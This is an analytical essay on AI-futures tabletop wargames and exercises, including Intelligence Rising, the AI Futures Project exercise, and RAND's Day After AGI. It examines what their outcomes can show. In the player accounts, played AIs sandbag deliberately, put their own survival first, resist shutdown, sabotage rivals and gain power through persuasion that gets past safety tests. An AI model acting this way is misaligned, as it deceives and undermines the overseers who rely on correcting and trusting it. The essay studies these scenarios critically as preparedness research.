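| Someone broke a treaty on radically transformative AI | "common" in the "few games" that had one | Players, after a private question from the facilitator |
| AI decided a US presidential election | "a small number of games" | The game's pace, dice and the facilitator |
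| A team delayed final deployment over imminent safety concerns | Never | Players, under victory rules that made waiting costly |

A phrase such as "quite a few" could mean eight games or twenty. Three people recalling four years of play will also remember a nuclear strike better than an uneventful negotiation, and for 26 of the games they had no form to check their memories against.

### Patterns that came from the players

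The formation of national blocs is the pattern least explained by the rules. Facilitators introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams and never told them to cooperate, but their players spent most of their turns around one table, planning as if they were a single team. The American government had to win over its companies, often by offering them friendly regulation, and they deceived it much more often than Chinese companies deceived their government. Most of the players were Western, though, so this may reflect how Westerners picture Chinese companies more than how those companies behave.

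Theft of AI secrets also resulted largely from players' choices. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and the bloc with more cyber power stole the other's research. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power for defence but still lost the dice roll. If the theft came on the final turn, a team that had seemed far behind could deploy as well.

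In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model in much the same way. The last of the 43 games took place nine months before that story came out, so the players cannot have copied the published version. While a company's security in a story is weak because the author needs it to be, players in the games who could have spent several turns on security often chose not to, and they were shocked when they lost their lead.

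The same race also led to attacks. When the leader seemed close to deployment, the bloc in second place sometimes launched a cyberattack or a military strike to stop it, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome of a game, and it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave everyone a reason to deploy faster. The facilitators' explanation is that a state may see a rival's radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already guarantees its independence afterwards.

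Watching this happen made the facilitators more worried that an AI race could cause a war and more willing to accept China winning that race, especially with an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. An analyst could have reached both views without running a game. The attackers also had an unrealistic advantage, since the game was about to end and they would not have to live with the consequences. But the facilitators had not built the attacks into the rules, and they kept seeing different groups make them.

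The facilitators noticed that building up hard power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grew in public, where other teams could respond, while cyber forces often grew in secret. Players also seemed to feel that hacking a rival broke fewer norms than attacking it with soldiers.

Treaties to slow down or to develop the final technology jointly were rare, and they usually failed. Under an optional rule, the facilitator privately asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is easier if the treaty has weak verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated.

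This result need not reflect badly on human nature, because a treaty can be likely to break even when each party usually complies. If four parties each comply 80% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The private question may also have led some players to consider cheating who otherwise would not have. The games suggest that a treaty that collapses after one violation needs very reliable members or very good verification. Most of these treaties had little time to develop either, because teams often negotiated them hurriedly near the end.

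Players representing companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but then put most of their talent into reaching the next level of the technology tree. As the final technology came close, they rushed to fill the gaps in safety research and tried to get governments to share the cost. This inconsistency follows from their incentives, since each company preferred that somebody else pay for a benefit everyone would receive.

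### Patterns that the rules favoured

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies outpaced governments in most games and that public policy was slow and reactive. But they also write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments acted early. A government team also gets only two policy actions for every two years of game time, far fewer than a real government takes.

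The players were still partly responsible for this result, because they were free to act early and mostly did not. Even when companies were close to automating large parts of the economy, some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance. The facilitators attributed this partly to the difficulty government players had in coming up with effective regulations. A civil service with a year to prepare might do better, or it might be just as slow for other reasons.

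The game's rules also largely explain why stability falls. New technologies bring concerns that lower the stability score, so it declines unless players use scarce actions to maintain it. In the study's example, it drops from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The rules also encourage players to stockpile military and cyber power, because a large enough lead in either wins the game.

The pattern of late nationalisation reflects both players' choices and the facilitators' rules. Governments often tried to take control of their companies towards the end of the game. China usually succeeded, while the United States more often ended up in a partnership that let the company decide on deployment. The facilitators made American attempts pass extra checks, which might represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company. An attempt that must pass two checks, each with a 50% chance of success,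 works only one time in four. These obstacles are realistic enough, but because the facilitators imposed them, the difference between the two countries can't be counted as a finding. The observation that governments waited so long to try is better evidence about the players.

Dice decide who wins American elections in the game, with some allowance for unemployment, unrest or foreign interference. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because the new administration broke with earlier agreements. Players decided what the new president would do, and the facilitators say that even American players were not good at switching from one party's president to the other's. The study lists no equivalent mechanism for a change of leadership in Beijing, which helps to explain why China seemed the steadier power.

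In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that conditions in the race are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that this was visible in real events. He may well be right, but the games do not measure how sensitive those conditions are, because their designers chose when elections happen and Western players in AI circles imagined what followed.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, often came up in the games but did not decide them. When China blockaded or invaded the island, American companies lost chips, and AI progress slowed but did not stop. The players chose the attack, but the facilitators determined its consequences, and Taiwan's modest role depended on their assumption that the island's largest chipmaker would be producing in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. They later noted that the plant was running late and would have limited capacity, so the real setback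 could be worse than in their games.

A later game shows that a facilitator can directly shape this part of the story. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The link between export controls and invasion is plausible, but the moderator introduced it.

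The designers also set the speed of AI progress. They made it faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that the world's politics would still be familiar when advanced AI arrived. To their surprise, real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to the pace they had expected. The technology tree proved more accurate than the choice of companies, which centred on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and included start-ups only as outside shocks. In reality, smaller companies built many of the best models. The game also requires every team to assign all its talent on every turn, so a company cannot leave its researchers idle.

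All this suits a game whose main purpose is teaching. The first of the three functions CSER lists for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible." Fast progress and frequent crises serve that purpose well, but their appearance in the game is not evidence that they are likely.

### The delay that nobody chose

Just before the end of almost all the games in the study, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

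This pattern is more interesting than most because the facilitator's question reminded players that they could wait, so they had not simply forgotten. Many of them also already worried about AI risk, so if anything one would expect these groups to wait too often.

Yet the same study reports that pausing AI development often prevented a catastrophe. The two statements are consistent because the successful pauses came earlier in the game, before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services. At that stage, players who stop are not giving up a victory that is one roll away, and they can use the extra time for safety research that improves the final roll. Avin and colleagues had already noticed in 2019 that players reached agreements more easily when cooperation began early or when they recognised a common threat.

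Waiting is much riskier at the end of the game. Suppose a team's system has a 60% chance of being safe now and would have an 80% chance after another turn of work, but a rival has a 30% chance of deploying first during that turn, with a system that is 60% likely to be safe. The team wins 60% of the time if it deploys now and 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8) if it waits, so a team that cares only about winning should deploy now.

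The world would be better off if the team waited. Counting the rival's safe victories, the chance of a safe outcome would be 56% + (0.3 × 0.6), or 74%, compared with 60% for deploying at once. In this example, a team would have reason to wait if it valued a rival's safe victory at more than about 22% of its own. Teams get no reward under the rules for a rival's victory, so that preference has to come from the players. Real companies and governments may put some value on a rival's safe success, or they may treat it as a disaster.

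The early pauses also call for caution, and the facilitators themselves describe them as "perhaps less realistic". Only a few games had an agreement to slow down or develop jointly, so "often" may refer to a handful of cases. Groups that agreed to pause may also have been more cooperative in general, and might have reached a good ending without a pause. Under the game's rules, safety research improves the final roll, so a pause that allows more of it is bound to help, but this doesn't show whether a real pause would produce usable safety research.

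### What zero in 43 can show

If teams in games like these delay with some probability *p*, and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 games is (1 − *p*)⁴³. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/43), or about 7%. At any higher rate, 43 games would produce at least one delay more than 95% of the time, so about 7% is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

But the games were not independent, because the same facilitator tends to describe the danger and phrase the offer the same way each time. A standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and *ρ* is the correlation between games with the same facilitator. If three facilitators split the 43 games equally, *m* is about 14.3. If *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is about 3.7, and the 43 games carry as much information as about 12 independent ones. The upper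 bound rises to about 23%.

Both figures are illustrative. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and it cannot be estimated from the data because every recorded outcome was the same. The true correlation could be higher. If games under the same facilitator were perfectly correlated, there would in effect be three observations, and the bound would be 63%. Treating the games as three equal groups is also a simplification, since facilitators shared some games and traded advice between others.

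The figure of 43 overstates how many games included the choice. Facilitators offered it in "almost all" games, and some games ended earlier because a team had won by other means. Using only the 17 games with forms, the bound would be about 16% if those games were independent.

The bound also depends on what counts as a delay. In one online game, the team playing China gained a decisive advantage in cyber power, then chose to spend years validating its safety procedures before fully deploying comprehensive AI services. The facilitators may have left this case out because no immediate danger prompted the caution, or because they were thinking only of teams with a close rival. Counting one such case among the 43 would raise the bound for independent games from about 7% to about 11%. The case also fits the incentives in the example above, because a team with no serious rival loses little by waiting.

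These bounds apply only to games with similar players, the same rules and the same people in charge. In those games, a last-minute delay was rare even among people who knew the arguments for one. This casts doubt on *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, in which a committee stops using Agent-4 while China is two months behind. It does not refute that ending, because the committee's members answer to angry voters, will have to live in the world they create, and vote before the final system exists.

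### Missing results

The facilitators' impression, from conversations during and just after games, is that players became more open to the idea of radical change from AI, more humble about strategic planning, and more aware of computer security. The team has also surveyed participants before and after playing, and CSER said on its page that publications using the surveys would appear shortly. The 2025 study described a separate evaluation, with surveys and interviews, as under way, but that evaluation does not appear to have been published by December 2026.

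The surveys could help separate learning from persuasion. If players leave expecting faster AI progress, they may have learned something about the world, or they may have absorbed a pace that the designers deliberately set high. A follow-up some months later, with a comparison group that read a written scenario instead, would be more informative than a questionnaire on the day of the game.

The 43-game study also leaves out every game that used the policy tree, which the designers added in 2023 and based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. No separate analysis of those games seems to have appeared. Comparing them with the earlier games could help explain why government players were slow. If they did much better with a set of policies to work from, the cause was probably a shortage of ideas, but if they stayed just as far behind, the limit of two actions and the speed of the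 technology tree would be likelier causes.

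## Participants' accounts: the AI Futures Project's exercises and similar games

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise set in the world of *AI 2027*. Nobody has compiled its runs the way the facilitators of Intelligence Rising compiled theirs, so most of the public evidence comes from players who wrote about playing a chief executive or a rogue AI for an afternoon. Each account covers one or two runs from one player's perspective, and people are more likely to write about striking games. But players can explain why they made their choices, while facilitators often have to guess.

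### How the exercise works

The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described his game in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). A dozen people sat around a conference table. Adler played the AI, two people opposite him played the US President and chief of staff, and the man to his left represented the entire AI safety community. In other runs, people have played AI companies, China, Europe and America's allies. Each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable at the pace of *AI 2027*. A facilitator from the AI Futures Project guides the game.

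Play begins in April 2027 of the story. An American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human, and China has stolen a copy and is running it. The project starts there because it considers this the last moment in the story that is close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, and no company's security is likely to be good enough to stop China. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves, so it lets players make the decisions.

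This opening settles several questions before players make any choices. In Intelligence Rising, players decided whether to steal AI secrets, so the frequency of theft was informative. Here, every run starts with a theft, and players cannot prevent the race from beginning. Most runs end with superintelligence, as one would expect when the AI improves this fast.

The AI's player first rolls dice to determine the AI's goals. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. In other runs the possible goals have included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. Rolling for goals avoids having to commit to one set, as *AI 2027* did with goals it considered fairly unlikely. In at least one run the other players did not know the result of the roll, which put them in the position of real developers, whereas readers of *AI 2027* are told Agent-4's goals.

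However, the odds assigned to the dice rolls strongly affect how the games end. Suppose that humans keep control in 80% of runs with an aligned AI and in 10% of runs with a misaligned one. Humans then keep control in 31% of all runs if the AI is misaligned 70% of the time, and in 52% if it is misaligned 40% of the time, even though the players make no better decisions.

### Outcomes without a tally

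The AI Futures Project describes the results of its exercises only in words. According to the project, governments sometimes fail to react, ceding power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not others. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war.

As of December 2026, the project does not appear to have published a count of these outcomes or the odds behind its dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were also vague about frequencies, but they explained how they had compiled their list of patterns. The lack of a count matters most for the concentration of power. According to its description, the Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), an interview with Kokotajlo, explains why "so many" of the games end with one person taking over the world. There is no such ending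 in the project's own summary, so outsiders cannot tell whether it happened in a quarter of the runs or most of them.

A table of each run's starting conditions, AI goals and ending would help readers separate the effects of the players' choices from those of the dice rolls. Even with more than 30 runs, the table would fit on one page.

### From the company's chair and the AI's

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played an earlier version of the game at a conference in November 2024, over four months before *AI 2027* came out. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), he recalled playing OpenAI as he thought Sam Altman would run it. He gave the alignment team roughly what it insisted on. His side tried to warn the President about alignment, but the President's player was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. A die roll then decided a power struggle over a merged American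 AI project. Mowshowitz lost and had to switch to playing Elon Musk.

Mowshowitz attributed the game's good ending to another die roll, which had given the AI almost ideal values. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but he thought it was too loose to work and that a misaligned AI would have prevented a stricter one.

Mowshowitz was most struck by how readily everyone handed decisions over to the AIs. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned, without manipulating anybody, because each player expected to lose if rivals delegated and they did not. He had known the argument beforehand, but found the pull to delegate stronger than he had realised. Playing can add this sort of evidence to reading, though this is evidence about one person in one game. He also heard that the one group with something like a national security background had produced a rather hopeful run, and wanted to know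 whether that would happen again.

People playing the AI have produced some of the least expected moves. Adler noted that his own plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence would devise, but a human can still think of things that other humans missed. Players have described three such runs:

- All the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to begin rapid self-improvement because they doubted that they could control the superintelligences it would produce.
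- The Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever they tried to draw out its abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. Its player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.
- The American AI stopped improving AI capabilities after the Trump administration took over its company, and demanded that people it trusted be in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

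The first run differs from *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals. The published story leaves out the possibility that an AI would fear its successor, which a single player suggested in the game. It is harder to say whether real AIs would hold back. A misaligned AI might reason, as companies do, that a rival will go ahead anyway. If aligning a successor is only slightly too hard for humans, an AI slightly better than humans might also solve the problem and go ahead. But a more capable AI may see the danger more clearly than humans do, which would make it easier for several AIs to agree to wait.

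In the second run, a well-meaning AI and a dangerous one would have looked much the same from the outside. The human players had to respond without being told which one they faced, and they guessed wrong.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played two versions of the exercise that differ mainly in which government takes the danger seriously. The games took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what happened but not who was involved, so he did not reveal his role.

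In the first version, the American government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily because the pause succeeded. No team in Intelligence Rising ever delayed its final deployment over imminent safety concerns. But the rules of Intelligence Rising rewarded winning, while the American government in this game wanted a pause from the start.

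In the second version, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was competent and cautious, and regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The other players acted as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributed the difference to what each side could do without a deal. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so if talks failed, it could expect to win the race while accepting some risk that the AI would take over. China had no such fallback, so in the first game it was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It tried to make a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the Americans. In the second game, even if China led on safety and spent everything it had on closing the gap in computing power, it would have nothing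 to offer an American side that was ahead and did not care about the risk.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a safe future is worth 1 in total, which a deal would divide between the two countries, and an AI takeover is worth 0 to both. If they race and the AI does not take over, the United States wins everything with probability 0.9 and China with probability 0.1. If both governments put the risk of takeover in a race at 30%, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, to the United States and 0.07 to China. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gives the United States between 63% and 93% of the total.

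If the American government sees no risk, racing is worth 0.9 to it, and only deals that give it between 90% and 93% of the future remain. If both sides also expect a deal to have a 5% chance of collapsing into disaster, the Americans need about 95% of the future and the Chinese about 7%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no deal is possible, however well China's player negotiates.

Kokotajlo agreed that China was in a difficult position, but thought China's player could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier. In the same calculation, if the Americans have only a 60% chance of winning the race when talks begin, they need about 63% and the Chinese about 29%, so a deal is possible again. But Kwa pointed out that the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves China little time. The designers chose that starting date, so they were partly responsible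 for China's weakness. China might have been in a much stronger position if the game had started two years earlier.

### How the AIs won

AI persuasion mattered a great deal in Kwa's second game. He concluded that an AI could in effect take over the world with persuasion skills that were very good but not yet superhuman. Once AIs passed a certain level of capability, every strategically important person needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. Persuasion could also make a relatively safe AI dangerous, because it might accept correction and obey the document in which its developers set out how it should behave, while steadily influencing the people who could rewrite that document.

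The AI in this game sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies tested it for safety and found nothing wrong, because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would not have engaged in. Kwa knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion and did not know how to build them. This gap may be the most useful result of the game, because researchers can look into it whether or not the rest of the story was realistic.

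The AI side was also more divided than a single character in a story would be. Copies with different system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) often came into conflict. During a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions.

Kwa was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. A human player cannot demonstrate superhuman persuasion, so the other players largely have to assume it. Mowshowitz had also found that his game depended heavily on when such abilities appeared.

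*AI 2027* gave persuasion much less weight. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander recalled that the team debated whether to include superhuman persuasion and weakly predicted that it was possible. He thought the story would change little without it, because the AI had so many other routes to power. In the games, players needed advice in every round, and persuasion determined whom they listened to.

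### What two runs can show

Two runs are weak evidence that American leadership was decisive. If humans had an even chance of winning in either version, a win in the first and a loss in the second would still occur one time in four. If humans instead win 80% of the time under a cautious America and 20% of the time under a cautious China, the same pair of results has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the second a probability of about 72%.

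Even that is generous, because more than one thing changed between the runs. The AI's player draws the AI's goals again for each game, and different people may have filled the other seats. If the first AI happened to have milder goals, the American government may deserve less of the credit. The organisers could keep the AI's goals the same and play each version four times, which is not many games for a group that has run more than 30. If the true chance of a human win were 80% with a cautious America and 20% without, the cautious-America runs would produce more human wins about 94% of the time.

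Writers can change a few conditions and keep the rest constant much more easily than people running a game can. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits *AI 2027* with two main changes: OpenBrain's rivals are only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. It keeps the same timeline so that readers can trace the effects of those changes, though the writer still chooses them.

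Kwa's bargaining argument depends less on the number of runs, because anyone can examine it, as with the calculation above, and disagree with a particular step. The game was useful because it made someone try to get a deal from a weak position and report why the attempt failed.

### Beside the two endings of *AI 2027*

The table compares the story with what the project and its players have reported, and shows who or what decided each point in the games.

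| Event | In *AI 2027* | In the exercises | What settled it in the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals a leading model | Before the endings split | Before play begins | The organisers |
| Superintelligence arrives | In both endings | In most runs | Mainly the pace set by the organisers |
| The AI's goals | Misaligned, until OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 in the slowdown ending | Different from run to run | Dice |
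| Leaders come to depend on AI advice | In the race ending | In the games that Mowshowitz and Kwa described | Players, given very persuasive or seemingly helpful AIs |
| An AI refuses to build a successor | In neither ending | In at least one run | The AI's player |
| World war | In neither ending | In a few runs | Players and the facilitator |

The dependence on AI advice is the clearest repetition, but Mowshowitz's game took place before the story was published and may be one reason the story includes the idea.

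Players added distractions and dead ends. In *AI 2027* a committee of senior people gives the warning about Agent-4 its full attention, while in Mowshowitz's game the President never got round to it. The person playing America's allies had so little influence that it became a running joke. In Kwa's second game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important. If the world's stock of AI chips equals 40 months of production, another month's production adds 2.5% to it. After strikes destroy three quarters of the stock, a month's production adds 10%. A writer could have worked this out, but only after thinking of the strikes.

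The exercises also leave out details about the AI company that matter a great deal in the story. Alexander considered the way the AIs communicate pivotal. In the race ending they think and talk to each other in a numerical code that researchers cannot read, while in the slowdown ending they keep to English. He also concluded that safety would depend on a few company insiders: the leadership, the alignment team and the employees who might revolt. In a game with a dozen players, one or two people have to represent all of these insiders, and a die roll decides much of what the alignment team would have been working on. The exercise is better suited to studying bargaining between governments than decisions inside a laboratory.

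### From the exercises to *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, is also a written scenario. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. The group calls its recommended policy Plan A.

Kokotajlo explained the agreement to Lawfare in August 2026. New chips go to data centres that are open to inspectors from several countries. Centres that only answer customers' questions keep their work private, and slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training new models. Centres that do research or training publish everything. This lets each government check that the other is complying, helps outside scientists study how the AIs work, and lets companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or country controls the technology.

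The plan also covers what happens if the agreement fails. Kokotajlo estimated that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundredfold increase makes it about ten times faster. If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the resulting race would be faster than the one it had prevented. Plan A gives both governments switches that can destroy the new centres. As a cruder safeguard, the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese theirs in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. The hope is that the owners would destroy their own chips first, so neither government would need to start a missile war to stop the other.

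The AI Futures Project says that tabletop exercises informed Plan A, as did conversations with company experts and policymakers, but it does not explain what the exercises changed. The best-documented change to the group's plans, the crash programme to develop verification, came from writing a draft. The missile strikes in Kwa's second game resemble the danger that the destruction switches are meant to reduce, but Kwa already knew of Plan A when he described the game, so the plan may well have come first.

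Kwa's first game was similar to Plan A and is the closest thing to a public test of it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the written scenario simply assumes the government does what its authors recommend, and in August 2026 he estimated an 18% chance that the United States would choose Plan A. The game began with a similar assumption, so it did not test the hardest part. Its result supports the claim that a determined American government could get an agreement, but does not show whether there will be such a government. Kokotajlo also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the written scenario until the deal with China, because he thought serious regulation at home would probably have to come first.

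After the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one reader argued that somebody might discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and that publishing all research would speed up the discovery. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if the two governments shared such a method in secret, each could use it without the other knowing. A game could explore this by giving one player the discovery halfway through and letting that player decide whom to tell.

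Kokotajlo would like policymakers to move toward war games. He told Lawfare that a war game scrutinizes a plan more closely than a written scenario does, because somebody has the job of breaking the plan. His example was Japan's preparation for the Battle of Midway in 1942. By his account, the officer playing the Americans in one of Japan's own games had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners set this result aside because they assumed the real Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

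### Two games by other organisers

D. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, tried out a larger game called The Endgame in Berkeley, with about 40 players and three rounds. Teams of three played the American and Chinese governments, investors, the public, the AI, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An earlier version included the European Union, but its players found little to do.

The game had almost no rules about resources. A company could announce a new model or a government could announce a cyberattack, and Phoenix decided what happened. The United States and China were soon at war, but this is hard to interpret because the players gave up nothing by declaring it. The team playing the public complained for two rounds and then attempted what looked like a coup against the American government, which was still unresolved when the game ended. Players were also confused about whether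 the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or people misusing a powerful model.

One participant who had played both games felt they had learned about as much from The Endgame in an hour and a half as from the AI Futures exercise in more than six hours. If that is typical, a short, loose game may be enough to introduce people to the problem, though its outcomes may still be less informative.

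Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran a game in Warsaw in September 2025 to find out whether animal advocates' strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played governments, AI companies, farming and alternative-protein companies, funders, the media and advocates in four rounds over three hours. The game's scenario began in January 2029, with China using AI to run large caged-chicken farms at home and in Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

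Campaigns against the Chinese chickens had little effect on consumers because the meat was cheap and plentiful. The American government banned cultivated meat in the first round, then took away some animal groups' charitable status. Advocates persuaded vegan employees at an AI company to strike over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike worked for a while. Once the company had AGI, it could replace the strikers, and the government ordered it to fire them. The game gave players a reason to ask how long sympathetic employees would keep their influence, whereas a written strategy could easily have assumed it would last. The movement also made unexpected gains, as employees at AI companies became rich and gave it hundreds of millions of dollars.

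One player admitted that the animal groups had come "woefully underprepared", which may partly explain their failure. Expertise in the game was also mostly in animal advocacy, and Sentient Futures cautioned that the game was only as good as the players' ability to think like the people they represented.

A short-lived pause agreement collapsed, and by the final round the United States and China were close to a world war. The organisers noted that all their runs had escalated in this way. But they had adapted the game from the AI Futures exercise, after playing the original once unchanged and receiving early guidance from its designers. They also introduced the arrival of AGI themselves, so the similar outcomes are weak evidence that a real race would end in war. The organisers found the escalation partly a nuisance, and wrote that if they ran the game again, they would make players spend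 more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

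## After-action reports from exercises with officials: RAND's Day After AGI series

Most of the players described so far came from AI research, AI companies or advocacy groups, and had to imagine how a government would behave. RAND has tried to include officials. In its Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people act as the US President's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. RAND then publishes after-action reports, which are accounts of what players said and did, compiled from notes after one or more runs.

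These exercises lie between a written scenario and a game. RAND's staff write the whole crisis in advance, and nobody plays an opponent. The players decide only what to advise, and their advice does not change what happens next. The reports are therefore mostly evidence of what officials and analysts ask for in a crisis and what they find they lack.

### How a session works

RAND used the Day After method to study nuclear proliferation and then attacks on computer networks long before it turned to AGI. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise on network attacks in which senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an invented crisis. Smith and colleagues adapted the method because they expect AGI's effects to be so large and hard to foresee that the US government will make most of its policy in response to particular incidents.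 Officials can still prepare for such incidents, and the exercises are meant to identify what they would wish they had prepared.

A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and make a recommendation to the President. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and the committee repeats these steps. The facilitator then asks the players to judge their earlier advice given what they now know. Some sessions end with backcasting, in which players discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the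 crisis.

The crisis is usually set 12 to 18 months after the day of the exercise, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but do not have to imitate anyone who has held it. They therefore do not need to guess how a particular politician would react, and the results do not describe any particular administration.

A dedicated note-taker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched then compare notes from several runs to identify the issues on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities they wanted, and the "playbooks" (response plans written in advance) they thought somebody should write. This record is better than the one behind Intelligence Rising, which relied largely on the facilitators' memories. But the note-takers also write down needs that a discussion only implied, so some of the published requests are the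 analysts' inferences. Because the analysts look for missing capabilities in every session, they will probably find some each time.

Rich Girven, who works on the series, wrote in an autumn 2025 post about the first of these reports that the team had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios, with over 1,400 player hours. That is about 27 player hours per run, or 13 to 14 people for two hours. According to the web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds. The four American after-action reports discussed below cover 46 runs, which is less than a quarter of the total if "hundreds" means at least 200.

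### The Robot Insurgency

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots and the computers that control American water and power supplies. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

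Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. They set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack happened in that period, but this does not count against the exercise, because Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness rather than prediction.

Most of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The table shows who took part in each run. "Principals" are the most senior officials, such as former deputy secretaries.

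| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 players had worked in government, including all 11 in the fourth run but only six of the 39 in the other three. The fourth run was in effect the only exercise with officials. The players in the other three were mostly people who study what officials do, and most of those in the third run were junior analysts.

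The officials were also not typical. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect and people recommended by invitees and its own AI experts. It deliberately mixed technical and non-technical participants, but even the non-technical ones were interested in AI. A real Principals Committee would probably include people who had never thought about rogue AI agents, so the discussions may make the government look better informed than it would be.

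### Who did it, and what to do about China

In the first turn, all four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the responses suited to each suspect conflicted. If China had done it, players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act forcefully to head off a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI could spread. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China near Taiwan while seeking its close cooperation.

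The best response depends on how likely it is that China launched the attack, as a rough calculation with invented values shows. Suppose the right response gains 10 points, confronting China over an AI's attack loses 20, and cooperating with China after it launched the attack loses 10. If *p* is the probability that China did it, confrontation is worth 30*p* − 20 on average and cooperation is worth 10 − 20*p*. The government could also take only steps that help whoever the attacker is, which the players called "no-regret" options. Their examples included strengthening defences for military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. If such steps alone are worth 2 points, they are the best choice when *p* is between 40% and about 73%. At *p* = 50%, learning who the attacker was before acting would raise the expected result from 2 points to 10.

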